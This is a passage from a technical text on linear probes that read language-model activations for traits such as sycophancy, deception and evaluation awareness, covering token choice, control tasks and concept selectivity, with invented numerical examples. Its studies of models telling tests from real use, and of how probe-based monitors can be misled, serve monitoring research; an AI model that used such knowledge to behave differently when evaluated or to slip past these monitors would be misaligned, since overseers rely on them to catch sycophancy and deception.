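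In their work on persona vectors, Anthropic's researchers used the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's reply would show a trait. They gave models system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, projected the activation onto the persona vector, and compared the result with a judge's rating of the reply. The correlation was strong for "evil", sycophancy and making up facts. But most of it came from differences between types of prompt, and it was more modest among prompts of the same type.

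An invented example shows how much this matters. Half of the system prompts encourage sycophancy and half discourage it. The probe's mean scores for the two halves are 4 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. The replies' mean ratings are 80 and 20, with a standard deviation of 15 within each half. Even if the score and the rating are unrelated within each half, the overall correlation is 60/√(5 × 1,125) = 0.8. Such a probe would detect only the instruction to flatter, which can also happen when a researcher trains a probe at a token before the reply.

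As in training, the remedy is to keep one system prompt and vary the user's messages. Sampling several replies to each message also shows how accurate a prediction at this token could be. If replies to the same message differ widely, no probe could predict those differences, because the activation before the reply is the same for all of them.

### How a question moves the score

Some developers ask a model to rate its own state, and a probe reading taken as the model answers could be used to check the rating. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether asking the question changes the reading. They studied eight chat models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Most topics were everyday matters such as moving house, and the rest were meant to elicit particular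 states, such as another rejected job application.

The researchers trained four probes for each model: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). Each probe was a difference in means scaled by variance, computed from replies to 20 to 24 neutral questions under opposing system prompts. On separate texts, each written to express one end of a scale, d ranged from 1.54 to 6.29 at the chosen layer. These values are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same texts to choose the layer.

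Martorell and Bianchi also ran two checks that did not use ratings. First, they steered each model in both directions along each probe, and a judge picked the reply steered toward the intended state as the better expression of it between 63 and 97 percent of the time. Second, they told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest way possible, then removed the instruction and scored the reply with the probe. In all 32 combinations of model and concept, the score was higher than for a reply to the opposite instruction, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant. These probes seem to respond to how a reply expresses the four states.

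The researchers then compared four readouts. Prior is the mean score over the assistant's reply. Start is the score at the token that opens that reply. Next is the score at the token that opens the assistant's following reply, after the user's real next message. For Post, they replaced that next message with a question, such as how happy the model is right now from 0 to 9, and read the score at the token that opens the answer. Next and Post therefore follow the same conversation and are read at the same kind of token, so they differ only because of the last user message.

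Replacing the real message with the rating question moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, up in some cases and down in others. A question about the length of the previous reply, which doesn't mention feelings, also moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

If scores at the opening token follow a bell curve and a cutoff flags 5 percent of ordinary readings, an upward shift of 3.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 93 percent, while an equal downward shift would reduce it to practically zero. A cutoff chosen on ordinary replies would therefore be useless after such a question, even with the same probe, layer and template token.

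The questions also changed which conversations scored high. A new cutoff could correct for a constant shift, which would leave the conversations in the same order, but not for a change in that order. Scores at Start and Next, the opening tokens of two consecutive replies, had a median correlation of 0.50. For Post and Next, the median was only 0.12 after the rating question and 0.15 after the length question, although Post and Next share more of the conversation than Start and Next do.

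Martorell and Bianchi describe this as the question displacing the probed state. That may be right, but the result for the length question also allows a simpler explanation. They used one template for all their questions, with an instruction to output only a number. The activation at the token where the model is about to write a digit could differ from one that precedes ordinary prose for reasons unrelated to happiness or interest. A probe fitted to averages over prose might pick up part of that difference. Testing questions that ask for an answer in prose, and requests for numbers unrelated to the conversation, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

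The readings after the question were somewhat related to the rating, so they were not just noise. Averaged over models, a one-standard-deviation difference in the Post score went with a difference of 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the concept. The range was 0.02 to 0.11 for Prior and −0.02 to 0.04 for Next. Where the association was positive and significant, Post explained an average of 13.6 percent of the variation in ratings and Prior explained 2.0 percent. After the length question, the association with that question's own Post score was only 0.01 to 0.07, so the two questions did not necessarily have the same effect, even though the displacement was similar in size.

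Steering gave some evidence that the models use these directions when they produce a rating. It changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, and the average change for each concept was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. But the ratings were not specific, since only 9 of the 32 were more closely associated with their own probe at Post than with any of the other three. In LLaMA 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

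Agreement between a model's rating and a probe score at the answer token is therefore weak evidence for either. The model produces the rating from that token, so a probe there may partly read the rating the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi point out. They used compressed versions of the models, one wording per concept and a simulated user, so the size of the shift may differ in other setups. The shift shrank by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of model size in LLaMA and by 0.11 in Gemma, which is far too slow for it to disappear by 27 billion parameters.

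Researchers studying welfare or personality should read the probe on the original conversation and ask any questions in a separate copy of it. If they have to take the reading after a question, the comparison group should contain conversations that end with a neutral question in the same format.

### One token or the whole reply

The best way to reduce a reply to a single score depends on how the trait is distributed across the reply's tokens. Suppose each reply has 100 tokens. Without the trait, token scores vary independently around their reply's mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the means vary between replies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the standardised separation d for three invented traits, using the same trait direction at every token.

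| How the trait raises the scores (invented) | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 0.5 at every token | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| By 4 at five tokens in the middle | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| By 3 at the last token only | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The mean probe score across tokens works best for a trait that is present throughout the reply, such as formality. The maximum works better for a single flattering remark in an otherwise neutral reply, because averaging dilutes the signal. The last token works best if the model gathers information about the whole text there. Real scores follow this pattern less neatly, because noise at neighbouring tokens is correlated and the trait direction can change from token to token, but these differences are enough to make two sound experiments disagree.

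Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether to probe the last token or combine several tokens. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that probes on averaged response tokens held up better on unfamiliar data than probes on the last response token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that the last token was significantly better than the mean or the maximum in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

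Stacey and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the answers the probe rates as least reliable. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Averaged over LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Readout | Same dataset | Test dataset left out of varied training data | Training on different tasks only |
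|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over response | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last response token | 0.57 | about 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Random response token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Last token before response | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The value of about 0.31 follows from the last token's average of 0.20 over the two harder tests. The mean and the last token performed almost equally on data from the same dataset, and they were also close when the training data came from a range of other datasets. The mean's whole advantage came from the hardest test, where the probe was trained only on different tasks. A random token also did better than the last one on that test, which suggests that the last token's activation depends heavily on how responses in a particular task end.

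*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests its probes only on examples from the datasets used to train them. The probes detect whether an answer to a question is true and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. Stacey and colleagues also found almost no difference when the test and training examples came from the same datasets, so most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of test data.

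The task explains some of the rest. For truthfulness, the AUROC of the mean was 0.007 to 0.016 lower than that of the last token, depending on the model, and two of the three differences were significant. For sentiment, it was 0.006 to 0.015 higher, but none of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A plausible reason is that the truth of a statement can depend on its last words, whereas a bad review is usually negative from the beginning. For example, "Sydney is the capital of" could still end in "New South Wales" or in "Australia".

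Taking the maximum over tokens lowered AUROC in all six combinations of model and concept, by between 0.043 and 0.101. This is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because the experimenters fitted the direction to activations at the last token and applied it unchanged to every other token. They acknowledge that a direction fitted to individual tokens throughout the text might do better. Taking the maximum with a direction fitted to averaged activations was also no better than using the last token, but this did not test a direction fitted to individual tokens.

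The two sets of experiments also differ in the type of probe and the source of the text, and neither tested these differences separately. Stacey and colleagues mostly used small neural networks and scored responses that the model had generated itself, while the other experiments used linear probes on texts from existing datasets. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can be substantially less robust, depending on how they are trained, so their results don't establish how a linear trait probe would behave at the last token of a very different kind of conversation.

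Bajwa and Poesio compared the last token, the mean and a learned weighting of tokens for deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Even within this one model, they concluded that the best choice depends on the behaviour and the data. For a persistent trait that a probe must detect in unfamiliar conversations, the mean over the reply is a reasonable starting point. For a trait that depends on the whole reply, such as whether it ends up endorsing a false claim, the last token is worth trying. A warning before the reply has to rely on the prompt tokens, even if a later reading would be more accurate. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, predicting correctness before the response rather than at its last token reduced the ratio from 0.57 to 0.46.

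### When a probe fails at one token

When a probe fails at one token position, the model can appear to lack the concept. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models for evaluation awareness, an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use. They took the difference in means at the last token from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as one stating that the model is talking to a real user and another stating that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They used this difference to score prompts from an honesty benchmark and from real user conversations. In every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

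In one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, only the earliest layers reached this level, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and later layers were close to chance. Anyone who tested only the middle layers at the last token, as is common, would have concluded that the model doesn't represent the distinction. When the researchers averaged the scores over all prompt tokens, the middle layers did separate the two groups.

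The success at the last token in the early layers of Nemotron3-49B is not very reassuring, because these layers may be picking up differences in wording and format between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers in their model mostly carry the literal, local content of the text. Heidari and colleagues also scored the prompts with random directions, which stayed near an AUROC of 0.5. This rules out the possibility that almost any direction would separate the groups, but not that the probe's direction detects the format.

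The failure in the later layers may also come from the direction rather than the token, as can happen when a persona vector is reused at a single position. Fitting a new probe to the last-token activations of prompts like those in the test, then evaluating it on held-out prompts, can check this. If the new probe succeeds, those activations contained the information and the original direction did not capture it. If it fails but a probe on activations averaged across tokens succeeds, the problem is more likely the choice of readout token.

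### The prompts behind the direction

A probe's direction depends on the prompts used to extract it as well as on the token. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured the prompts' effect on the direction for evaluation awareness. He wrote six framings that presented a task as an evaluation and six that presented it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs, all with the same task text. For each pair and each of ten models, he took the difference in mean activations between the two framings as the direction.

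When Noël extracted a direction twice with the same pair of framings but different tasks, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. These directions were averaged over the prompt, including the tokens of the framing itself. The gap remained when Noël read only the last token, with similarities of 0.98 for the same pair of framings and 0.35 for different pairs.

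Noël's other results show that the framing changed the probes' answers, which cosine similarity alone would not prove, as Ying and colleagues made clear. He calculated the correlation between probe performance and model size in four Qwen2.5 models. With one framing of the evaluation and three framings of ordinary use, the correlation was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. A correlation over four models is fragile, but the slope for a given pair was largely reproducible with a different half of the test examples, and both signs also appeared in two other model families.

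In Noël's main analysis, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the probes' performance. The framings ranked the models differently, and this effect was 13.4 times as large as the corresponding effect of the test examples, so more test examples cannot solve this problem. Noël also tried twelve versions of the processing procedure that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in unstated details, such as whether the average included the beginning-of-text marker and tokens containing only spaces. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other single component.

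These numbers may not carry over to sycophancy or calm, because evaluation awareness is not a personality trait. But the method is the same, and trait pipelines often rely on about five pairs of system prompts. If a researcher extracts one vector from the last prompt token and another from the whole reply, using different system prompts for each, a difference in performance could come from the prompts rather than the token position. Both vectors should come from the same conversations, with the same tokens excluded and the same layers considered.

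The comparison should be repeated for each pair of system prompts, including pairs that weren't used to choose the position. If the colon beats the last reply token with four pairs out of five, that is some evidence for the colon. If the better position changes with almost every pair, an average over all five would hide that the position hardly matters or that its effect depends on the wording. For ranking models, Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The measured differences among the four Qwen2.5 models were so small that no number of framings would have been enough without more test examples.

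## Evidence from random labels

As data leakage showed, a probe can score well by memorising particular questions instead of detecting the trait. Training a probe on random labels measures how well it can do this, because memorisation is then the only way it can succeed on new examples.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this method for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. They drew the random tags in proportion to the real tags' frequencies, so that guessing common tags would help about equally on both tasks.

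Grammar is no use for predicting these tags. A probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag, so the best it can do is get every word right that occurred in training and guess the rest. Random-label selectivity is

selectivity = A(real) − A(control)

where A(real) is the probe's accuracy on the real task and A(control) is the accuracy of an identical probe on the control task, both on test data. AUROC can take the place of accuracy.

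Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with small neural networks on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The figures are percentages of words:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

On the real task the three probes are nearly tied, but the networks can memorise far more. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the networks' small gain in accuracy may come from this extra capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. They also concluded that probes with the usual settings are much larger than necessary. Cutting the one-layer network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8 to 80.6 percent, but on real tags only from 97.3 to 97.2 percent. Smaller training sets and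 penalties on large weights could also help, at the right settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

The networks also made different mistakes from the linear probe. In a company name such as "Environmental Systems Co.", they often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

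Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found a similar difference between probes in newer models. They tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, with random labels assigned to word forms, and linear probes were on average more selective than small neural networks. Linear probes can still memorise, though, and in Hewitt and Liang's experiment a linear probe got 71 percent of the meaningless tags right.

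### When the readout token is always the same

A trait probe often reads at a token that is the same in every example, such as the colon after "Assistant". Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one random label, so every example would get the same label. The control probe would get every example right by always predicting that label, so selectivity could not exceed zero. AUROC would be undefined because it requires examples of both classes.

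The random-label control still works if the word at the readout token varies. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the last token before it. For the control, they assigned a random label to each distinct final token. They also tested a lookup table that ignores the activations and predicts whichever answer was more common after that token in training. The lookup table was 84.7 percent accurate, compared with 66.9 percent for always guessing the more common answer overall. The probe reached about 93 percent, so the identity of the final token could account for roughly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

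Giving each example its own random label doesn't solve the problem at a fixed token either, because the training labels then carry no information about the test labels. The control probe scores at chance on the test set however much it can memorize, so selectivity equals the score on the real labels minus chance.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) use this form of selectivity in *Where meaning lives*. They predicted 58 properties of words, such as how positive people find them, from the activations of ten models. For the control, they shuffled each property's values among the words. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Because each word had a single value, the shuffled values of the test words were unpredictable, and the control R² was between −0.58 and −0.01.

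Selectivity in this study is always higher than the raw score because it subtracts a negative control score, and the gap is largest where the control probe overfits most. This affected the choice of layer. In the models that read text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers accounted for about 30 percent of the best layers by raw R², but only 7 percent by selectivity. Only the shuffled-label scores can produce that difference. A layer can therefore look more selective because its control probe overfits more, which is a poor reason to choose it. Shuffled labels are still useful for checking a pipeline for leaks and for estimating how high a score can be by chance, which matters for acceptance thresholds.

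Wang and colleagues had the same problem with random labels that did repeat. They predicted statistics of single words, pairs and triples, such as how often one word follows another, and gave each a random value as a control. But they split the data so that no word, pair or triple occurred in both the training and test sets. The control R² was negative throughout, and selectivity for some tasks was above 1, the highest value R² can take.

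A control is therefore informative only if it assigns the random labels to something that the probe can recover from the activation and that occurs in both the training and the test data. In a trait dataset, good candidates are the question, the topic and the prompt template.

### Position in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses such a control, based on a token's position. Two open models solved questions from 25 tasks step by step. The researchers then copied the activation at one token from this reasoning into a second run, where the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their linear probes predict that outcome from the copied activation.

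Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a token's position. The same positions also recur across examples, since nearly every chain of reasoning has a tenth and a fiftieth token. The researchers kept all tokens from one question in the same part of the data to stop the probe from recognising questions. They also trained two control probes to see how much the probe could gain from position.

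The first control, called the origin control, assigns the same random label to all activations at a given position. A probe that succeeds on it can recognise positions. The second, the within-position control, shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. This keeps each position's real success rate but randomises which activations are labelled as successes. A probe can beat chance on this control only if it recognises positions and success rates differ between them.

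| Labels (mean AUROC over 25 tasks) | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes can recognise positions to some extent, but this explains little of their performance. A task about tracking three shuffled objects shows why both controls are useful. In Qwen, the real probe had an AUROC of 0.802. The within-position control reached only about 0.53, so position would hardly have helped the probe to predict the real labels. The origin control reached about 0.71, so the probe could have used position, and selectivity was only 0.09. Judged by the origin control alone, the probe might seem to owe most of its success to position.

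Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes, but selectivity reported without the real and control scores can make a useless probe look mildly successful. For Qwen on a causal judgement task, selectivity was 0.042, but the real AUROC was only 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across parts of the data. The control score was slightly below chance.

### A design for 40 questions

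Suppose a sycophancy dataset has 40 questions, five on each of eight topics. A model answers each question under five pairs of opposed system prompts, which gives ten replies per question and 400 in all. A judge labels each reply as sycophantic or not. The researcher then runs the replies through the model again without the system prompts and records the activation at the marker that closes each reply, which is always the same token.

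The rule for training a probe was to keep all replies to a question in the same set. A control that assigns random labels to questions needs replies to each question in both the training and test sets, because a probe cannot learn the label of a question it has never seen. The researcher therefore divides the data differently for the control.

To test whether a probe can memorise the questions, the researcher picks 20 of the 40 questions at random and labels all their replies 1 and the other replies 0. The researcher trains the control probe on the 320 replies from four pairs of system prompts and tests it on the 80 from the fifth pair. Every question therefore occurs in both sets, but the system prompts in the test set are new to the probe. The researcher does this with each pair as the test set, repeats the procedure with perhaps 20 random labellings, and averages the results.

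To test for memorised topics, the researcher labels four of the eight topics 1 and the others 0. This time the probe trains on four questions from each topic and is tested on the fifth, so the test questions are new but come from topics in the training set. There are 70 ways to choose four topics out of eight, but swapping the two labels gives the same task, so there are only 35 distinct labellings and the researcher can run them all.

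The control should use the same layer, estimator and penalty α as the real probe and differ only in its labels. Retuning α on the random labels would give the control a different capacity for memorising. Mehrafarin and Konstas also reuse the penalty they chose for the real probe.

The question control will often score high, even though the probe is linear. To memorise the labels, the probe needs weights that give the right output for each question's average activation. That is only 40 conditions on 4,096 weights, so a solution almost always exists. The probe's accuracy on new replies depends on how closely replies to the same question cluster around their average.

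The real probe runs on both splits, and on a third in which entire topics are new. The results might look like this:

| Test set (invented AUROCs) | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompts, same questions | 0.94 | 0.97 (by question) | −0.03 |
| New questions, same topics | 0.88 | 0.70 (by topic) | 0.18 |
| New topics | 0.86 | 0.50 (by topic) | 0.36 |

The first row shows that questions are slightly easier to recognise than sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the real probe relied on recognising them. The real probe's AUROC falls by only 0.06 on new questions, where it can't recall question labels, and by another 0.02 on new topics. Memorised questions and topics therefore contributed little, and 0.86 is the AUROC to report. The selectivity of 0.36 adds no information because it is just 0.86 minus the chance level of 0.5.

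If the real AUROC had fallen to 0.60 on new questions, a likely explanation, given the control score of 0.97, would have been that the probe was recognising questions it had already seen. But the new questions might also have been harder for other reasons, so the researcher would still need to measure how much a probe could gain by recognising questions.

That gain depends on how unevenly the real labels fall across questions. If every question has five sycophantic replies and five others, recognising the question is worthless. Now suppose the model finds some questions hard to answer honestly, so that 20 of them have eight sycophantic replies out of ten and the other 20 have two. A probe that does nothing but tell these two sets of questions apart places 80 percent of the sycophantic replies and 20 percent of the honest ones in the high group. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

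0.8 × 0.8 + ½ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

without any information about the replies themselves.

The within-position control also applies here. The researcher shuffles the real labels among the replies to each question, so that each question keeps its share of sycophantic replies, and trains an identical probe. If this control scores 0.79, recognising questions could account for most of a real score of 0.85. If it stays near 0.5, recognising questions is not a concern. The researcher has to shuffle the labels separately in the training and test sets. Otherwise, a question that happens to get many positive labels in training has fewer left for the test, and the control falls below chance.

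A simpler check is to compare scores only between replies to the same question. A probe that detects only the question gives both replies about the same score, so its AUROC on these pairs is about 0.5.

### Low and negative selectivity

Real properties can also produce negative selectivity. Wang and colleagues probed two small models for, among other properties, a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure and its distance from the word it depends on. Selectivity was negative for both properties at every stage of the models' training, although the probes' accuracy on the real labels improved. The random labels depended only on which word it was, which a linear probe can easily read, whereas depth and distance depend on the rest of the sentence. The control task was therefore easier, and the probes' higher accuracy on it is not evidence that the models lack these properties.

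Li and Subramani found selectivity close to zero for a different reason. Their probes had to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes did this with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the early layers, but they predicted a random label for each word form about as well. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. This is reasonable, but low selectivity was almost inevitable because the word form nearly determines the base form, so the real task also amounts to recognising word forms. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for grammatical features such as tense and number, which many different words share.

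A trait dataset can have the same problem. If half of the questions always get sycophantic replies and the other half never do, the real labels also serve as question labels. A question control will then match the real probe's score whether or not the probe detects sycophancy, so subtracting one score from the other can't distinguish the two cases. The researcher needs new questions or, better, questions that draw both kinds of reply.

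### Does the control measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn, since the random labels are nowhere in the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that the result depends on the activations as well. They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that trains a prefix to the input, after which the model itself outputs the part-of-speech tag. They then repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

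| Method (accuracy in percent) | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Real tags, random model | Random tags, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Prompting is the least selective method in the trained model, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. It learns the least in the random model, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it adds little of its own. Its accuracy on random tags falls from 74 percent in the trained model to under 8 percent in the random one. If that accuracy measured only the method's capacity, it should be about the same in both models.

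This objection is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's own results support it. The same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent on its second. The first layer was 0.6 points more accurate on real tags, but the second was 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang explained that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so part of its advantage may come from word identity rather than from a better representation of grammar.

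So a control score depends on both the probe and the activations it reads. Comparing the selectivity of two estimators is fair if both use the same layer and token. The two ordinary probes in the table don't meet this condition, because the logistic regression used GPT-2's last layer and the neural network used a learned mixture of all layers. If a sycophancy probe is more selective at the colon than at the end of the reply, the trait may be clearer at the colon, or the question may be harder to recognise there. To tell which, readers need the real and control scores for each token, not only the difference between them.

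In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection, arguing from information theory that a probe need not be weak. If the aim is to find out how much an activation reveals about a trait, the relevant quantity is the mutual information

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

where T is the trait label and h the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's expected loss on fresh examples, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, can't be lower than H(T | h). Therefore H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

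In the earlier example, each activation has two entries and the trait is present exactly when their signs differ. If the trait is present half the time, the activation carries one bit of information about it. The best linear probe assigns a probability of one half every time, so its loss is one bit and its estimate of the information is zero. A small neural network could bring the loss close to zero, for an estimate of nearly one bit. Choosing the linear probe because it is more selective would therefore give the wrong answer about how much information the activation carries.

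I think this argument is right if the goal is to learn whether the activation contains information about the trait, but trait probes usually serve another purpose. An activation is computed from the text, so it can't contain more information about the trait than the text does, and a capable judge that reads the conversation may well extract more than any probe. A linear probe adds evidence that the model encodes the information along a direction, which also makes it possible to steer the model with that direction.

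The two sides disagree less about memorisation than it may seem. The bound requires fresh examples, and if the test questions are new, memorising labels from old questions makes the loss worse. Hewitt and Liang's controls matter most when the training and test sets share words, questions or topics, as in their tagging experiments.

### Memorisation and correlated concepts

Memorisation is unlikely to explain a probe's score if the probe does well with real labels on new questions and topics, and random-label controls show that it could gain little from anything the training and test sets still share. The controls cover only the features the researcher tested, so the probe could still rely on a template or stock phrase that was not given random labels.

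Random labels also can't show which concept a probe detects, although Tikhomirova and Wulff present selectivity partly as protection against probes that exploit correlations with unrelated properties of words. Suppose positive words are more common, and a probe for positivity actually detects how common a word is. It will predict the real ratings fairly well and the shuffled ratings not at all, as a true positivity probe would.

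The hypothetical sycophancy probe that detects friendliness would pass every test in this section. If every question has equal numbers of gushing and curt replies, the probe's AUROC stays near 0.98 on new questions and the shuffled control stays at 0.5, so its selectivity is about 0.48, almost the maximum. Randomising the labels breaks their link to both friendliness and sycophancy, so the score drops by the same amount whichever trait the probe detects.

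## Evidence from control concepts

Testing the hypothetical sycophancy probe on friendly, honest replies can show whether it detects sycophancy or friendliness, which random labels cannot show. Friendliness is a control concept, which is a real concept that the probe should ignore because it is not the trait. Concept selectivity is how much more strongly a probe responds to its trait than to control concepts.

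The response follows from the formula for the probe score. If a control concept shifts the average activation at the readout token by Δc, the average score changes by

w·(h + Δc) + b − (w·h + b) = w·Δc

The average score therefore stays the same exactly when the weights are at right angles to Δc. To estimate Δc, the researcher needs two sets of texts that differ in the control concept but not in the trait, such as friendly honest replies and curt honest ones. Comparing friendly and curt replies in general would not work, because the friendly ones may also be more sycophantic.

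### Random examples and named concepts

Researchers first tested concept directions against random examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the concept activation vector, which comes from a linear classifier that separates a network's activations for examples of a concept, such as stripes, from those for random examples. The paper's TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along this vector would raise the network's output for that class. If the step raises the "zebra" output for 90 percent of zebra pictures, stripes have a score of 0.9.

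Even two random sets of examples give a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, with new random examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later version of the test, which compares the scores with those from vectors fitted to tell one random set from another. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test underestimates the variation among noise vectors, and proposes measuring it directly by shuffling the concept labels many times.

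These tests can reject a vector that reflects only an accident of sampling, but they can't show which concept a vector represents, because random examples differ from the concept's examples in many ways at once. Identifying the concept requires a control that the researcher names in advance.

### Three measures of concept selectivity

The first measure is the standardised response,

w·Δc / √(wᵀΣw)

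This is the formula for d with the control's shift in place of the trait's, so the two numbers are comparable. In the invented sycophancy example, the response to friendliness among honest replies is 2.8, and the response to sycophancy among friendly replies is 0.2. The d of 3.0 between sycophantic and curt replies is the sum of the two.

The second measure is the AUROC for the control concept with the trait held fixed. Among honest replies, a random friendly reply outscores a random curt one 98 percent of the time, whereas with a selective probe the figure would be near 50 percent. The researcher should compute the same AUROC among sycophantic replies and average the two AUROCs' distances from 0.5. Averaging the AUROCs instead could hide a problem, because 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other would average to 0.5, the same value a selective probe would give.

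The third is a table of every probe against every concept. The table below gives standardised responses for three invented probes, each measured with the other concepts held fixed as far as possible:

| Probe (invented) | Sycophancy | Friendliness | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Friendliness | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Calm | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so the sycophancy probe is in effect a second friendliness probe. The calm probe's response of 1.9 to the calm texts shows that these texts do shift activations, so the sycophancy probe's response of 0.6 to the same texts is meaningful. If even the calm probe had scored near zero, the texts might not have been calm, and a low response from another probe would prove nothing.

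A substitute that takes less work is to correlate probe scores on ordinary text. At the token that opens a reply, the scores of Martorell and Bianchi's probes had a median correlation of 0.37 with the same probe's average over the reply, and a median absolute correlation of 0.14 with the other probes. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) reports a weak negative correlation between probes for warmth and competence, and takes this as evidence that they measure different things. But weakly correlated probes can still share a flaw. The paper notes that casual language may seem both friendly and unprofessional. If both probes respond to it, their scores will move in opposite directions, and this is hard to distinguish from a real difference between the traits without texts that vary only in how casual they are.

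When there are many controls, the strongest response matters more than the average. Suppose the sycophancy probe has a response of 2.8 to friendliness and 0.1 to each of 19 other concepts. It will flag most friendly replies, which are common, yet its average response is only 0.24. Adding more irrelevant concepts would lower the average further without improving the probe.

The largest of many estimates is also partly due to chance. With 50 texts on each side of every contrast, the standard error of a response near zero is about 0.2. If the probe doesn't respond to any of 20 independent controls, the largest estimate will still typically be around 0.4 in absolute value. The researcher should therefore measure the control with the largest estimate again on fresh texts before drawing a conclusion.

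### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The trait shifts the average activation by (2, 1), and the control shifts it by (0, 2).

The difference in means gives w = (2, 1). The standard deviation of the score is √(4 + 1) = 2.24. The trait raises the score by 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, so d = 5/2.24 = 2.24. The control raises it by 1×2 = 2, so its standardised response is 2/2.24 = 0.89.

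To remove the control direction, the researcher subtracts the part of w that lies along it. That part is (0, 1), which leaves w = (2, 0). The score's standard deviation is now 2 and the trait raises the score by 4, so d = 2.00. The response to the control is exactly 0. If scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for the trait falls only from 0.94 to 0.92.

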